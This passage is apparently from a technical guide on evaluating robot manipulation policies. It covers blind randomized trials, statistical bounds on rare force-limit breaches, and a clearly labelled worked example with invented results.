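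π0.5's success rates of 10% and 6% are too close to tell apart, but the failures behind them differ. With objects in their usual regions, the gripper mostly ended near the right object without grasping it. With objects anywhere, it mostly ended somewhere else.

SmolVLA had seen every object and every region in training, but not in the new pairings. Its collapse on those pairings suggests that it had learned where each object usually lay instead of what it looked like. Emukpere and colleagues conclude that a policy can still be able to grasp when it fails to connect the instruction to the object.

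A robot that stops next to the right object but misses the grasp may benefit from another attempt, whereas one that goes to the wrong region would probably go there again. The score sheet should therefore record which object the robot approached and whether it gripped anything, as well as whether it finished the task.

### Blind trials in random order

A person comparing two versions of a policy, such as one from before recovery training and one from after, can easily favour one of them. The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes a way to prevent this that was used in 1,800 real trials. In each bundle of trials, every policy ran once from the same starting layout, in random order, and the evaluator didn't know which policy was running. To restore the layout between runs, the evaluator matched the live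 camera image to an overlay of the planned scene.

Running the policies together also keeps changes in the room from biasing the comparison. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, but in none of eight runs from the same starting layouts after someone reorganised the lab. If they had tested a second policy only after that, the change would have made it look far worse than the first. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) uses similar blind blocks and also compares each test layout with the nearest training layout to show how new it is.

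The Toyota researchers had other people recheck about 27% of the score sheets and found a discrepancy of 2.3% in the recorded successes. That is acceptable for comparing success rates but larger than a 1% rate of force-limit breaches, so a sensor rather than a person should detect them.

Two of the simulated tasks also show how time limits and stalling can make success rates misleading. On a task of turning a mug upright, success was lower in simulation than on the real robot. When the researchers cut the real runs off at the simulator's time limit, the real success rate fell to a similarly low level. A short limit can also cause a slow recovery to be counted as a failure. On another task, a policy succeeded in 33.5% of runs and never left its starting position in 89 of 200. An engineer who saw only the success rate might have looked for bad grasps instead of stalling.

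### How many clean trials are enough

If the true rate of force breaches is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which Gao and colleagues write as

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Trials without a breach | Breach rate could still be | Chance that a policy with a true rate of 0.5% has no breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
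| 20 | 13.9% | 90% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 78% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 61% |
| 299 | Just under 1% | 22% |

Fifty trials without a breach are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true breach rate as high as one run in 17. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence takes 299 trials without a breach. A policy with a true rate of 0.5% would usually fail that test. To have a 90% chance of passing, a policy needs a true rate of about 0.035%, nearly 30 times lower than the 1% limit.

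A plan that tolerates one breach needs 473 trials to support the same claim. The team has to choose between the two plans before testing starts. If it starts with 299 trials and adds more whenever a breach occurs, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The formula also assumes independent trials. Three attempts at the same cup share a layout and a camera calibration, so they don't count as three independent trials. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robot tasks, makes the same point about jobs within a continuous run, where each job starts from the state the previous one left. If 50 clean trials replay ten failures five times each, and replays of the same failure always turn out alike, the trials provide closer to ten trials' worth of evidence, and the upper bound rises to 26%.

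Measuring success rates takes fewer trials, but still more than researchers usually run. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, reports that when the success rate is near 50%, the uncertainty is about ±30 percentage points with 10 trials and ±10 points with 100. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of robot hands, found a median of 15 real trials per condition among papers that reported a trial count. Abuelsamen calculates that detecting a 20-point difference in success rate between two policies takes 57 matched pairs of trials, assuming that their outcomes differ on 30% of starts. Nobody has yet run the full protocol based on these numbers.

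Sequential tests can stop as soon as the evidence is clear, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends them to graded scores. Abuelsamen cites a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish but only 18 with graded scores. The method helps compare how well policies complete a task, but it doesn't replace the 299 trials, because predicting rare breaches from milder forces would require guessing how often the force jumps on contact.

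Simulated trials cannot easily replace the missing real ones either. Abuelsamen also cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real ones on the same task.

### A worked example with invented results

The following results are invented. They describe a policy that puts a cup on a shelf in at most three attempts, with steady force clipped at 20 newtons and peak force limited to 30. Before testing, the team set two requirements. The policy may run only if tests show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs exceed the peak limit before the first miss. It may retry on its own only if it also completes 50 trials from its own failures without exceeding that limit. If the policy misses in 10% of runs and then exceeds the limit in 5.8% of those, this would add about 0.6 percentage points to the overall share of runs that exceed it.

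| Invented results | Nominal | Own failures | Moved cup | Forced slip | Blocked path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trials | 300 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| First-attempt success | 270 | – | 24 | – | – |
| Success after a retry | 21 of 30 | 29 of 50 | 3 of 6 | 16 of 30 | – |
| Stopped or backed off | – | – | – | – | 26 |
| Median time off the demonstrations | 3% | 46% | 9% | 38% | 52% |
| Median peak force | 6 N | 14 N | 7 N | 12 N | 19 N |
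| Highest peak force | 41 N | 47 N | 22 N | 39 N | 24 N |
| Episodes above 30 N | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

For the nominal and own-failure trials together, the forces by attempt are:

| Invented results | Attempts | Median peak | Highest peak | Above 30 N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First attempt | 300 | 6 N | 19 N | 0 |
| Second attempt | 70 | 13 N | 41 N | 4 |
| Third attempt | 31 | 17 N | 47 N | 4 |

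The policy completes 291 of 300 nominal runs, and a report with a single number would show only this 97% success rate. The two breaches in these runs both happened during retries. No run had a breach before its first miss, so the policy meets the first requirement. It clearly fails the second, with six breaches in 50 trials.

The force logs show short spikes as the gripper comes down to a cup lying on its side. The clip can't prevent these spikes because they are impacts. It did limit the force in the blocked-path trials, where the robot kept pushing until time ran out in four runs but stayed below 30 newtons.

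The team therefore decides to switch retries off. After a miss, the robot will stop and call a person, which lowers unaided success to 90% and means a call in about one run in ten. In four of the 30 nominal misses, the robot never retried and carried an empty gripper to the shelf, so the stop has to be triggered by the gap between the fingers rather than by the start of a retry. The trials didn't include this stop, so the team has to test it before release. To restore retries, the team adds a speed limit for the last 10 cm above the table and repeats the own-failure trials with 50 failures not used in earlier tests.
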